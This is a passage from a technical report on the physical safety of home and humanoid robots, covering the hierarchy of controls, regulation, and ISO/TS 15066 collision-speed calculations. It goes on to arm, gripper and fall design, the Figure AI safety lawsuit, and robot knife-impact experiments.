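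The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Dyreborg and colleagues rated the evidence for 38 of the 120 interventions as high quality, 32 as moderate and 50 as low. The figure of 0.28 for engineering controls comes from only two studies, one of a safer box cutter and one of a safer container for used needles. The container greatly reduced injuries from containers (0.18) but reduced needle and blade injuries overall much less (0.85). The randomized figure of 0.72 comes from a single trial of safer needles, which also had a group that only discussed needle safety for an hour. The discussion did better than the safer needles (an odds ratio of 0.45 against 0.72), though both results could be due to chance.

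The categories also favour engineering. The review counts surgeons' double gloves and a new firefighters' uniform as engineering controls, and both had large effects, but NIOSH would normally class them as protective equipment. Safety policies and procedures, by contrast, had only two studies, too few for any conclusion. (The text and tables of the review also disagree in places. The long-term odds ratio for enforcement is 0.77 in one and 0.96 in the other.)

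For robots, the most important gap is that the review uses "passive" and "active" differently from Hendershot. In the review, a passive control works without any decision by the worker, such as a catheter with a safety device that triggers automatically. A camera that stops a robot's arm would therefore be passive in the review's classification and active in Hendershot's. So the review supports taking the decision away from the user, but gives no evidence that a fixed guard protects people better than a sensor. Even under the review's own definitions, the difference between passive and active controls is uncertain. In the studies that tracked injuries over time, the pooled odds ratio was 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones.

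### Hospital wards and hot workplaces

Some researchers doubt that ranking controls by type is useful. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, studied clinical teams in four hospitals of Britain's National Health Service. The teams had training in methods from hazardous industries and used them to look for dangers before anyone got hurt. Two teams worked on medication errors, one on sepsis and one on blood clots. They planned 42 controls in total, which the researchers sorted by the NIOSH levels. One was a substitution, six were engineering controls, and the other 35 were administrative, near the bottom of the ranking.

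Liberati and colleagues argue that the ranking itself may be at fault, though another reading is that hospitals are bad at designing controls. They say the ranking is based on a control's type and not its quality, so a lecture and a realistic team simulation get the same low rank because both are "training". The ranking also doesn't account for whether a control suits its hazard. If staff make a mistake because they don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment. It also leaves out the things that determine whether a control lasts in practice, such as support from managers and senior doctors.

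The types can be misleading, even in their own list. They classed prescribing software as an engineering control, but it held back each prescription until a pharmacist had checked it, so it still depended on a person's attention. A trolley that kept all the equipment for treating sepsis in one place was classed as administrative, although it was a physical change that worked whether or not anyone remembered a rule.

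But Liberati and colleagues did not measure whether any of the 42 controls made patients safer, so their study cannot show that the clinical teams chose well. It does show that teams mostly choose low-ranked controls, and it gives good reasons to think that some of these controls are underrated.

Research on heat tests the hierarchy more directly, because it measured effects. *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain* (Morris, Jay and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 systematic reviews of ways to protect people who work in the heat. Cooling the surroundings was the most effective measure, which is consistent with the hierarchy. Cooling clothing came second, even though something a worker has to wear would normally rank near the bottom.

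On the review's scale from 0 to 3, air conditioning scored 3.0 in the best setting, such as a small room, but only 0.75 in the worst, such as outdoors. Suits cooled by air or liquid scored 3.0 at best and 2.3 at worst. So the suits, though a lower-ranked control, were clearly better where air conditioning could not work. Letting workers' bodies adapt to the heat for two weeks or more scored 2.9 and cost nothing, but it changes the worker without reducing the heat.

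These findings are also limited, because most of the reviews covered only athletic performance and few looked at ordinary work. Morris and colleagues found the cooled suits expensive and impractical for most jobs, since they usually need a tube to a cooling unit. Lighter cooling vests scored just 1.7. The ratings for cost and practicality are the researchers' own judgements.

Defenders of the hierarchy can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that the ranking is the order in which a designer should look for controls, not a prediction of how well each will work. Hendershot's "usually (but not always)" already allows for exceptions. Liberati and colleagues themselves accept the hierarchy as an aid to brainstorming, and mention a tool of this kind that helped people think of more controls and more varied ones.

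The reply that the ranking is only a search order is a good one, and it explains why the search should start at the top. People tend to think of training and procedures first, as the clinical teams did, so they need prompting to look elsewhere. But if the ranking is only a search order, a designer cannot reject a well-tested warning sound in favour of an untested guard simply because guards rank higher, and has to find out which one works.

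### When the law says "consider"

A few governments have required companies to look for inherently safer designs. In January 1999, after a series of accidents at oil refineries and chemical plants, an ordinance took effect in Contra Costa County, California. Companies had to consider inherently safer ways to design new processes and to make any changes that a plant's regular hazard analysis recommended. *The Regulation of Inherent Safety* (Moore, 2003) describes the ordinance's first years from the viewpoint of a consultant to the industry.

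The resulting changes mainly added or improved layers of protection, such as alarms and shutdown systems, around unchanged hazards, so most were not inherently safer in the strict sense. The county's health department judged the ordinance's reduction of existing hazards to be "minor if any at all".

The word "feasible" is part of the explanation. The ordinance counted only "feasible alternative" equipment, processes, materials, layouts and procedures as inherently safer systems, and companies said that most changes to existing plants were too difficult or too expensive. Officials suspected them of not taking the law seriously and pointed out that accidents were still happening. One county supervisor proposed letting the health department order a specific technology when a company rejected a safer option. Moore opposed this, arguing that the people who know a process best should decide how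 to run it. But they would also have to pay for the change, which is a reason for someone else to check their decision.

Moore's stronger point is that the law should aim to reduce the risk to neighbours, and several layers of protection may do that as well as a safer process would. This fits the view of the hierarchy as a search order. But someone has to show that the layers do reduce the risk that far, and the county mainly counted companies' changes by type. Moore gives no accident rates from before and after the ordinance, so we can't tell from his account whether it made anyone safer.

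The ordinance also had companies review one recommended change at a time, so they looked at parts of a process and seldom at the whole. The health department wanted a separate study of each complete process. Safer options were also much easier to adopt in new designs than in existing plants. New Jersey later introduced a statewide requirement to review inherently safer technology, which, like the ordinance, let companies reject options as infeasible.

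The federal government followed in 2024. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed new accident-prevention requirements on 27 February that year and announced on 12 March 2025 that it was reconsidering them, according to its page about the rule. The rule required many refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer technologies and alternatives. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026; RIN 2050-AH37), published on 24 February, proposes to cut this back because, the agency says, no specific data show that such requirements reduce accidental releases. That fairly describes the evidence from Contra Costa County, but EPA began reconsidering the rule about a year after signing it, which left little time to collect data.

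In the proposal, the agency estimated that over ten years the 2024 rule would have led companies to spend about $176 million on initial evaluations, $257 million on assessing whether the safer options were practicable, and $1.7 billion on putting them into effect. These forecasts suggest that the agency expected real changes to plants as well as paperwork.

The law firm Spencer Fane says in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* that the proposal would eliminate the analysis requirements. Some form of them would apparently survive, since the EPA's estimates still include $88 million for initial evaluations. The change was still a proposal at the beginning of July, when SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) appeared, and Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of 2026.

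### One process and many tasks

The clearest lesson for robots is to choose controls that work without a decision by the user. This matters even more in a home, where rules and training have little effect, than in a hospital or a logging company. Timing also matters, because a robot maker that first considers safer options after choosing the motors and building the arms has to change an existing design, like the owner of an old refinery.

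The evidence for ranking fixed barriers above sensors is weaker. The ranking rests on engineering arguments about what can fail, and the injury studies did not test it. Those arguments are good, but a designer should still compare the particular barrier with the particular sensor.

The biggest difference between a chemical plant and a general-purpose robot is that the plant runs a known process. Engineers can list its materials, temperatures and pressures, go through the hazards one at a time, and look for a safer alternative to each. The robot has no fixed list of tasks, which affects the choice of controls in two opposite ways.

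Controls lower in the ranking tend to suit hazards that come from the surroundings. A designer cannot remove a danger that nobody has thought of, such as a particular blanket on a particular heater, so the robot has to notice it at the time. Similarly, Liberati and colleagues suggest that in hospitals, strict controls on exposure suit care that staff can define precisely, while monitoring and adapting may suit more fluid settings.

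When a hazard comes from the robot's own body, not knowing what tasks the robot will do is a reason to try the highest-ranked controls first. A lighter arm hits less hard in any task, including ones its maker never imagined, while a filter has to recognize the danger in each new situation.

Feasibility is also a bigger loophole for robot makers than for refineries. A refinery's operator has to argue that a safer process could not make its particular product, while the maker of a general-purpose robot can reject almost any limit on strength, speed or sharpness by saying that a customer may someday need more. To close the loophole, the maker should record which job needs the ability, how much of it the job needs, and how often the job comes up. The maker would then write "lifting a full saucepan takes a 2 kg payload", which a reviewer can check, rather than "users may need more strength". If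 only one rare job needs a faster arm, the maker can ask whether the robot should do that job at all.

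## Setting limits on mass, force and speed

A maker who knows that lifting a full saucepan takes a 2 kg payload still has to decide how heavy the arm may be and how fast it may carry the pan. For blunt impacts, such as a rounded forearm bumping into someone's chest, ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for factory robots that work alongside people, provides a formula. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot systems, kept the same contact limits, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Both documents are for industry, so the designer of a home robot can use the method but has to be careful with the numbers.

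### From a bump to a speed limit

The formula treats the robot and the person as two blocks with a spring between them. The spring stands for the flesh at the point of contact, and k is its stiffness. The mass of the robot's block, m_R, is the effective mass the person feels in the collision. This is less than the robot's total mass, because the base stays still and the parts of the arm near the shoulder hardly move. The mass of the person's block, m_H, depends on the body part. It is smaller for a forearm, which swings away easily, than for the chest, which takes much of the body with it.

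Suppose the robot moves at speed v and the person stands still. On contact the spring starts to compress, which slows the robot and pushes the person away until both move at the same speed. Because the total momentum stays the same, that shared speed is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H). At this moment the flesh is at its most compressed and the force on it peaks. The two blocks now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference has gone into the spring, and it equals

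½μv², where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R).

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). If F is the largest force the body part should bear, setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(μk).

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call this limit "severely conservative". One reason they give is that the specification assumes the two bodies do not bounce apart, when real ones partly do. Zanella and colleagues seem right to answer that a bounce makes no difference, because it comes after the force has peaked.

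Benzi and colleagues have a better case on the robot's effective mass. The specification's rule of thumb is m_R = M/2 + payload, where M is the total mass of the moving parts. This gives about 5.5 kg for a small commercial arm made by Franka Emika, but Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, calculated 2.9 kg from the arm's actual posture and weight distribution. In Zanella and colleagues' figures for a Franka arm, using the rule cuts the average permitted speed for a chest impact by 43%.

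But the rule can also permit a speed that is too high, for example when a robot's outstretched arm strikes a person fingertips first, along its own length. The arm cannot fold in that posture, so the person feels far more of its mass.

### The home robot's speed limits

Each of the home robot's arms has 10 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload, so m_R = 10/2 + 2 = 7 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's values for each body part. For an adult's chest, m_H is 40 kg and k is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 newtons per metre. The force limit for a brief impact is 280 N, about the weight of a 28 kg load. That makes μ about 5.96 kg, and

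v = 280 / √(5.96 × 25,000) ≈ 0.73 m/s,

roughly half of walking pace. An impact at this speed presses the chest in by 11 mm and stores about 1.6 joules in it.

Halving the arm's moving mass to 5 kg would raise the speed limit by only a fifth, to 0.88 m/s, because the mass is under a square root in the formula and the pan weighs as much as before. Even a weightless arm would have to stay below about 1.3 m/s with the pan in its gripper. With the original arm and a 5 kg payload, the limit drops to 0.63 m/s. Slowing the arm has a larger effect than lightening it, since halving the speed halves the force.

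These figures are for transient contact, a brief impact in which the struck body part is free to move away. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps or presses the body part against something, such as a hand against the counter. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets the clamping limit for most body parts at half the transient limit. Zanella and colleagues argue that the formula should also treat a trapped body part as infinitely heavy because it cannot recoil, which makes μ equal to m_R. The specification omits this change, but the table below includes it for the original arm carrying 2 kg.

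| Body part | Force limit, free / clamped | Speed limit, free | Speed limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N / 140 N | 0.73 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Forearm | 320 N / 160 N | 1.28 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N / 140 N | 1.38 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Forehead | 130 N / 130 N | 0.20 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Face | 65 N / 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 0.09 m/s |

A free hand has the highest limit because it is so light that the robot's arm knocks it aside. The limit falls to about a seventh of that when the counter is behind the hand. A robot that wipes worktops will often move towards hands with a hard surface behind them, so it should be designed for the lower limit.

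The face is the bigger problem. In guidance that expressly excludes household robots, DGUV tells factories to lay out the work so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head. That is feasible when adults stand at a bench, but a four-year-old's face is at about the height of a kitchen counter, where the home robot does most of its work. At 0.14 m/s, moving a pan 60 cm from the counter to the stove takes about four seconds instead of less than one, but few kitchen jobs need a fast arm.

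Instead of applying the lowest speed limit everywhere, a maker can have the robot adjust its speed to whoever is nearby. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot that detects it can only hit an arm or torso, and cannot trap it, may move more than ten times as fast as one always limited to the speed allowed for a clamped face. Safety would then depend on the robot's cameras and software. If the home robot's gearing allows 0.73 m/s and the software fails to detect a child, the arm can hit the child's face with about 330 N instead of 65 N. Gearing the arm down to 0.14 m/s removes this dependence, but as noted earlier, a slower arm may press harder.

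Limiting the robot's speed also doesn't limit the person's. The v in the formula is the speed at which the two approach each other, so someone who walks into a motionless arm at 1.4 m/s exceeds the chest limit. Making the arm lighter or softer helps in this case.

If the robot drives forward with its arm held rigidly in front of it, the mass of the whole robot, including the base, contributes to the collision, and μ approaches the person's own effective mass. For a free chest, the speed limit then falls towards 0.28 m/s, but not below it, however heavy the robot is. An arm that gives way at the joints would keep most of the base's mass out of the collision.

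### Where the force limits come from

The specification limits both pressure and force, and the two sets of limits came from different research. Only the pressure limits are pain thresholds, though people often describe all the values that way. For the pressure limits, scientists at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. According to DGUV, the limit for each place is the third quartile of the results, so about three in four volunteers had begun to feel pain by that pressure.

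The speed formula uses force limits drawn from a review of 180 publications. DGUV describes these limits as thresholds for injuries below the mildest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

A robot has to respect both the pressure limit and the force limit. Pressure matters more for a small contact, such as a corner or a knuckle of the gripper. Force matters more for a broad one, such as the robot's flat forearm, which can bruise deeper tissue without hurting the skin. A curve in the research report DGUV (2019) shows the permitted force rising with the contact area and then leveling off. For the breastbone, with limits of 120 N/cm² and 140 N, it would level off at about 1.2 cm². Zanella and colleagues say that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed, but on this curve that works only until the force limit applies.

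The doubling for brief impacts, which does not apply to the head, is less certain. The Mainz study tested only slow pressure, and the factor of two comes from older publications, which suggested at least two. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later applied impact and pinching loads to more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure gauge. It calculated new limits for all 29 places, but the 2025 standard kept the old ones.

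Zanella and colleagues defend pain as a cautious basis for limits, because pain usually begins before even a mild injury. Kirschner and colleagues object that pain doesn't show how severe an injury could be, which a risk assessment needs to establish. Pain-based limits seem sensible for ordinary bumps, since a family won't keep a robot that regularly hurts them. They are less useful for comparing rare accidents, because a force just over the limit and one that breaks a bone both count as failures.

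The largest omission for a home is children, because the volunteers were all adults. Suppose a child's chest moves in a collision like a 10 kg mass instead of a 40 kg one, with all other values kept the same as an adult's. The permitted speed rises from 0.73 to 0.87 m/s, because a lighter body moves away more easily. But the impact sends the child off at more than three times the adult's speed, towards whatever is behind them. DGUV says that a robot must not knock anyone over, but the formula does not include this requirement.

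The formula also does not cover long contact, such as helping someone out of a chair, where a steady load can strain a joint or muscle. DGUV says that the eyes and larynx must never be points of contact, however low the force. Sharp objects need separate treatment.

### Lighter and softer arms

A designer can lighten an arm by using thinner or lighter parts, but these bend more under load, so the hand is positioned less accurately. The designer can also move the motors out of the arm. If 4 kg of the home robot's arm consists of motors in the elbow and wrist, putting them in the base and connecting them to the joints with cables, or tendons, reduces the moving mass to 6 kg and raises the chest limit to about 0.84 m/s. The cables stretch, rub and wear, so the arm loses some precision and needs more maintenance.

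Gearing can make a robot arm behave as if it were heavier than it is. A motor's rotor has inertia, or resistance to changes in speed, and a gearbox multiplies it by the square of the gear ratio. A rotor with an inertia of 1 kg·cm² behind a 100:1 gear has the same effect at the end of a 70 cm arm as about 2 kg of extra mass. The specification's rule of thumb leaves this out, which is another reason for care with geared-down arms.

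A spring between the gearbox and the arm keeps much of the rotor's inertia out of a sudden collision. Two papers from 2004 developed this idea. Zinn and colleagues divided the work of each joint between a large motor near the base, which does the slow, heavy lifting through a spring, and a small motor at the joint, which makes quick corrections. Bicchi and Tonietti proposed joints that change their stiffness during a movement, so that the arm is stiff for slow, precise movements and soft for fast ones.

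Springs reduce precision too. If the home robot's shoulder had a spring with a stiffness of 500 newton-metres per radian, picking up the 2 kg pan would make the hand sag by about 2 cm. The controller can measure and correct the sag, but a soft arm also wobbles, which is a problem when pouring soup and a more serious one when chopping near someone's fingers. A joint with adjustable stiffness can avoid some of this, but it usually needs a second motor, which adds weight. Springs also store energy, so an arm that catches on a drawer and breaks free can whip forward faster than its motor could drive it.

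Padding is a simpler way to raise the speed limits. If the forearm had a foam cover as stiff as an adult's chest (25 N/mm), the foam and chest would act as two equal springs end to end in an impact. This would halve the overall stiffness and raise the chest limit from 0.73 to 1.03 m/s. For the face, which is three times as stiff as the chest, the same foam would double the limit from 0.14 to 0.29 m/s. Halving the arm's weight would raise the face limit only to 0.16 m/s, because the head is light and most of the arm's extra mass has little effect on the impact.

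The foam has to be thick enough not to compress fully on impact, about 2 cm for the chest. It also has to survive grease, washing and a hot stove, and it cannot cover the pan or the fingers that hold it. When the robot clamps someone, padding spreads the motor's force over a larger area but does not reduce it.

Software can imitate some of these measures. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm respond to contact as if it were lighter. In simulation, this let the arm move faster within the specification's limits. Zanella and colleagues review other controllers that cap the robot's energy, or the rate at which it can deliver energy to a person.

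These are all active controls, and they have very little time to respond. When the home robot hits someone, the force peaks about 24 milliseconds after contact with the chest, or 9 milliseconds after contact with the face. The padding and the lighter arm work from the first millisecond. Sinha and colleagues argue that hardware limits what safety software can achieve, and that soft, mechanically safe designs reduce the harm when control fails.

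### Crash tests and trapped hands

The two 2004 papers used the Head Injury Criterion, an index from car safety that combines the head's acceleration with how long it lasts. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, point out that both papers measured acceleration in metres per second squared, but the index needs it in g, multiples of the acceleration of gravity. Because the index raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this mistake makes a collision look about 300 times worse than it is.

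Haddadin and colleagues then took a lightweight arm to the German automobile club's crash-test centre and ran it into a dummy, and evaluated heavier industrial robots as well. When the head was free to move, blunt impacts at up to about 2 m/s scored far below the level that car safety engineers associate with serious head injury, even with a very heavy robot. The formula suggests why. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, μ is close to the mass of the head, so making the robot heavier still adds little. (The index doesn't cover broken facial bones, which take much less force than a serious brain injury.)

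This ceiling doesn't apply when a person is clamped against a wall, because μ then equals the robot's effective mass and each extra kilogram makes the impact worse. The motors may also keep pushing after the impact, and Haddadin and colleagues found that even a light robot can then cause serious injury. The crash tests therefore weaken the case for using a very light arm to protect people from free impacts, but they support limiting how hard any arm can push.

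The formula is also least accurate for clamping. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into a fixed device that measures force, at speeds that should have produced 280 N on a trapped hand. One arm, the Techman TM5, reached 427 N near the middle of its working area and 292 N further out. For the back, the formula mostly erred on the safe side by overestimating the force, often by more than 100 N. A maker can use the formula for a first design but then has to measure the forces on the finished arm.

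They also found that the specification's definitions conflict for a very common case. Many modern arms detect a collision and back away within half a second. If such an arm briefly traps a hand, the contact counts as quasi-static because the hand cannot move away, but also as transient because it is short. Depending on which definition is applied, one of the tested arms could approach the hand at 1.25 m/s or at 0.28 m/s. The higher speed would have produced more force than the measuring device could take, so they didn't try it.

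Weaker motors protect a trapped hand whichever reading is correct. Holding up a 2 kg pan takes only about 20 N, well below the 140 N limit for clamping a hand, but the motors must also support the arm's own weight. If the home robot's arm is modelled as a stiff lever, 70 cm long, with its 10 kg spread evenly, the shoulder motor needs about 48 newton-metres of torque to hold the arm and the pan level. If the motor drives the empty arm downwards with the same torque, the arm's weight adds to the force, and a hand caught halfway along the arm feels about 235 N.

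A spring that balances the arm's weight removes most of this force. The motor then has to hold up only the pan, which takes about 14 newton-metres, and the force on the caught hand falls to about 40 N. Doubling that torque to leave a reserve for friction and acceleration still keeps the force well below the limit. The spring adds bulk, and the arm will drop if the spring breaks. The robot would also be too weak to push a knife through a raw squash.

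### Robots that can fall

All of this assumes that the robot stays upright. A 65 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m releases about 510 joules (65 × 9.81 × 0.8), more than 300 times the 1.6 joules in the permitted chest impact. The floor and the robot's own joints would absorb most of that in a typical fall. But even 1% of the total is about 5 joules, three times the permitted amount, and the floor would prevent a toddler lying on it from recoiling.

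Legs also take away the usual safe response to a fault, which is to cut the power. Without power, a wheeled robot stops where it is, provided that brakes or balancing springs hold up its arms, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over. Its emergency stop has to keep the motors running until the robot has knelt or sat down. This relies on the battery, sensors and software, any of which may be the reason for the stop.

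*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found growing interest in controllers that cope with hardware failures and falls. These controllers can make falls rarer or steer them away from people, but they do not reduce the energy of a fall, which depends on the robot's weight and height. A 30 kg robot with the same drop would release about 235 joules, less than half as much but still about 150 times the chest figure. A robot that crouched while working would have a shorter drop, but it might not reach the stove.

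The home robot in this example has wheels, which avoid most of the problem but can't handle stairs or high thresholds. It can still tip over if it reaches too far with a heavy pan, or if a child hangs from its arm. A heavy battery low in the base makes this less likely, but the extra weight makes the robot more dangerous if it pushes someone against a wall. For a family that lives on one floor, wheels seem clearly the better choice. In a house where the laundry is upstairs, legs would be useful, and the maker would need to weigh that against the risk of a fall.

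### NEO and the Figure lawsuit

1X has tried to make a humanoid light and soft enough for homes. When it opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it said the robot weighed about 30 kg, had a soft polymer body and motors that pull on tendons, and could lift about 70 kg. Lifting that much takes nearly 700 N, five times the clamping limit for a hand or a chest. Low weight and tendons make a bump gentler, but they don't limit how hard a robot can squeeze. A robot this strong needs active control by software to limit its force around people.

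Figure AI, which makes humanoids for factories and homes, announced its Figure 03 in the same month. The company said the robot was 9% lighter than its predecessor, with soft textiles on the outside and foam where the joints could pinch someone. These measures are sensible, but a buyer would also need to know the speed and effective mass of the arms to work out the force of an impact.

On 21 November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Gruendel says that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, about the robot's power, and that the company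 fired him in September, days after his most direct complaints (Newsio, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, 2025).

*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) quotes the best-known allegation, that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Breaking an adult's forehead takes roughly 4,000 N, about thirty times the specification's limit for that part of the head. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" a safety plan after presenting it to investors. Figure replied that the allegations were false and that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. By December 2026 the press had reported no ruling or settlement.

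The dispute is partly about how much protection a robot needs before it works near people, and makers are already planning to have robots do so. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, but says the standards for this are far from ready. The formula for a blunt impact already exists, and a maker could publish the measured impact force of its robot's arms on each part of the human body, at the robot's top speed and with its heaviest payload.

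## Choosing grippers and tools

Using weak motors in a robot's arm doesn't limit its grip strength, because the gripper has its own motor. An arm that can push on a person's trapped hand with only 40 N may have a two-fingered gripper that squeezes three times as hard. The robot needs that force to hold a pan, but the gripper would apply the same force to a child's finger caught against the handle.

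### How hard the fingers have to squeeze

A common type of gripper has two flat fingers that close on an object from opposite sides and hold it by friction. If each finger presses with a force F, friction lets it carry at most μF. Here μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object, not the reduced mass of the collision formula. The two fingers together carry 2μF. They have to support the object's weight, mg, and an extra ma when the arm accelerates it upwards at a. A safety factor S allows for bad estimates, so each finger needs a force of

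F = m(g + a)S / (2μ).

With an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a safety factor of 2, the home robot must grip its 2 kg pan with about 47 N per finger if the handle is dry (μ = 0.5) and 118 N if it is greasy (μ = 0.2). For a greasy 5 kg pot, it needs about 295 N per finger, more than twice the 140 N limit for clamping an adult's hand.

Moving the pan more gently hardly reduces the grip force needed, because most of the load is the pan's weight. Cutting the acceleration to 0.5 m/s² only lowers the force for the greasy pan from 118 N to 103 N, while wiping the handle lowers it to 47 N. The robot's two arms can carry 2 kg each, so even together they can't carry the 5 kg pot. A gripper strong enough to hold the pot would therefore make the robot more dangerous without letting it do anything new.

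The formula applies only when the fingers hold the pan in line with its centre of mass, but a saucepan's handle sticks out to one side. If the fingers press on the sides of the handle 20 cm from the centre, the pan twists downwards with a torque of nearly 4 newton-metres. Two round pads, each 2 cm across and pressing with 47 N, can resist only about 0.3 newton-metres. The pan would tip and spill the soup even if the handle never slid out of the grip. Preventing this by friction alone would take a gripping force of nearly 600 N, so the designer needs a different way of holding the pan.

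### Holding a pan with less force

The table compares the main alternatives on the same 2 kg pan. The forces come from the formula, so they leave out the twisting.

| Gripper | Squeeze per finger | What it can no longer pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flat fingers | 47 N dry, 118 N greasy | (the starting point) |
| Rubber-faced fingers | 30 N dry (μ = 0.8), much more if greasy | Very hot handles |
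| Ledge and hook | None | Anything without a handle of the right size |
| Suction cup | None | Cloth, bread, colanders, narrow handles |
| Soft fingers | Same force over a larger area | Heavy or very hot pans, bare blades |
| Motor capped at 60 N | At most 60 N | Greasy objects over about 1 kg |
| Fingers that open only 5 mm | Any | Anything thicker than 5 mm |

The ledge and hook hold the pan by its shape, so grease makes no difference. The ledge goes under the handle near the pan, and the hook goes over the handle further back. If they are 8 cm apart, the ledge pushes up with about 60 N and the hook pushes down with about 40 N, which supports the weight and stops the pan from tipping. The pan's weight produces these forces, so an empty hook can't crush anything, although a finger between the ledge and the handle would still get a painful pinch. The home robot could have a ledge and hook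 on one arm and a general gripper on the other, but it would struggle with jobs that need two general grippers, such as folding a sheet.

A suction cup also holds without squeezing. If a pump lowers the pressure under it by 60 kilopascals, a cup 3.2 cm across can lift a smooth 2 kg jar from above with the same safety margin. The cup needs a good seal, which a crusty loaf does not provide.

Soft fingers reduce the grip force needed only when they curl under the object and hold it partly by shape. Soft fingers pressed flat against a greasy handle still need 118 N each, because contact area doesn't appear in the friction formula. Spreading that force over 6 cm² instead of 1 cm² does lower the pressure from 118 to about 20 N/cm², which is much gentler on a tomato or a fingertip.

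Hard fingers should at least have rounded corners. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger use a tolerance for bruising and crushing from forensic research, which holds that a blow injures tissue above 2.52 joules per square centimetre and that bruises appear below that. The 1.6 joules permitted for a blunt impact on the chest would exceed this threshold if a corner concentrated the energy on less than about 0.6 square centimetres.

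A weak motor or a slipping clutch can cap the grip force mechanically. With a cap of 60 N, the gripper can hold about 2.5 kg by a dry handle but only 1 kg by a greasy one, so the robot would have to wipe the pan's handle first. A software cap on a stronger motor is an active control, and so is a slip sensor, which lets the gripper hold lightly and tighten only when the object starts to move. The sensor reduces the force in most jobs, but the motor can still deliver its full force if the sensor fails.

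The cap on grip force also has to account for the gripper's shape. Fingers that pivot like the jaws of pliers press harder near the pivot, so a child's finger caught halfway along them feels twice the force it would at the tips. Fingers that slide together in parallel mostly avoid this.

Gripper fingers that open only 5 mm can squeeze as hard as the designer likes, because even a small child's finger doesn't fit between them. They can hold a plate by its rim or a baking tray by its edge. An ordinary pan handle is several times too thick, but the maker could sell pans with a thin steel tab on the handle. The family would have to buy those pans, but only once.

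### When the power fails

If a gripper's gears turn easily in both directions, its jaws relax when the power fails and it drops the pan it was holding. Gears that can't turn backwards, such as a screw drive, keep the jaws in place, but then nobody can pull them apart by hand to free a trapped finger.

A spring that closes the fingers with about 50 N each is a reasonable compromise. That force is just enough to hold even the greasy 2 kg pan once the arm has stopped, with no safety margin, and an adult can force the fingers open against it. The designer should add a release lever that works without power. A suction gripper can keep its vacuum for a while with a valve and a small reservoir, but any leak limits how long it can hold the object.

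The ledge and hook need no power to hold the pan, as long as the arm stays up and level. This makes them the best of these grippers for hot soup. They can handle fewer kinds of objects, but that matters less because the other arm can pick up small things.

### Ten newtons on the edge of a knife

A blade makes even a gentle push dangerous because it concentrates the force on a small area. A push of 10 N, about the weight of a litre of milk, produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm² on an area of 1 mm². The limit for pressing on the breastbone is 120 N/cm². To stay within that limit, the robot could push on the same area with only 1.2 N, which is too little to cut a carrot.

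Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger also quote forensic measurements of the force needed to stab someone. The average was 76.5 N through bare skin and 173.2 N through three layers of typical clothing. The limit for clamping a chest is 140 N, so a robot could stay within every limit for blunt contact and still push a knife through bare skin. Cutting skin by drawing a sharp edge along it takes much less force than stabbing.

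Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* that the contact data in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the industrial robot standard, do not cover edged or pointed objects. Makers of robots that handle knives therefore have to look elsewhere for evidence.

### A robot stabs silicone, a pig and a researcher

In the best-known experiments, at the German Aerospace Center, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues mounted a kitchen knife, a steak knife, a scalpel, scissors and a screwdriver on a robot arm and drove them into soft materials (*Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, 2011). They glued each tool into a rigid mounting so that nothing would cushion the impact. The arm weighed 14 kg and had a torque sensor in every joint.

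In one test, the arm pushed the kitchen knife at 0.25 m/s, which is slow for a robot, towards a point 8 cm deep in a block of silicone. The knife went in 35 mm, with a force of 220 N, before a mechanism meant to protect the arm itself stopped it. Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, a report on the group's 2010 results, says that a wound this deep in the chest could reach the heart.

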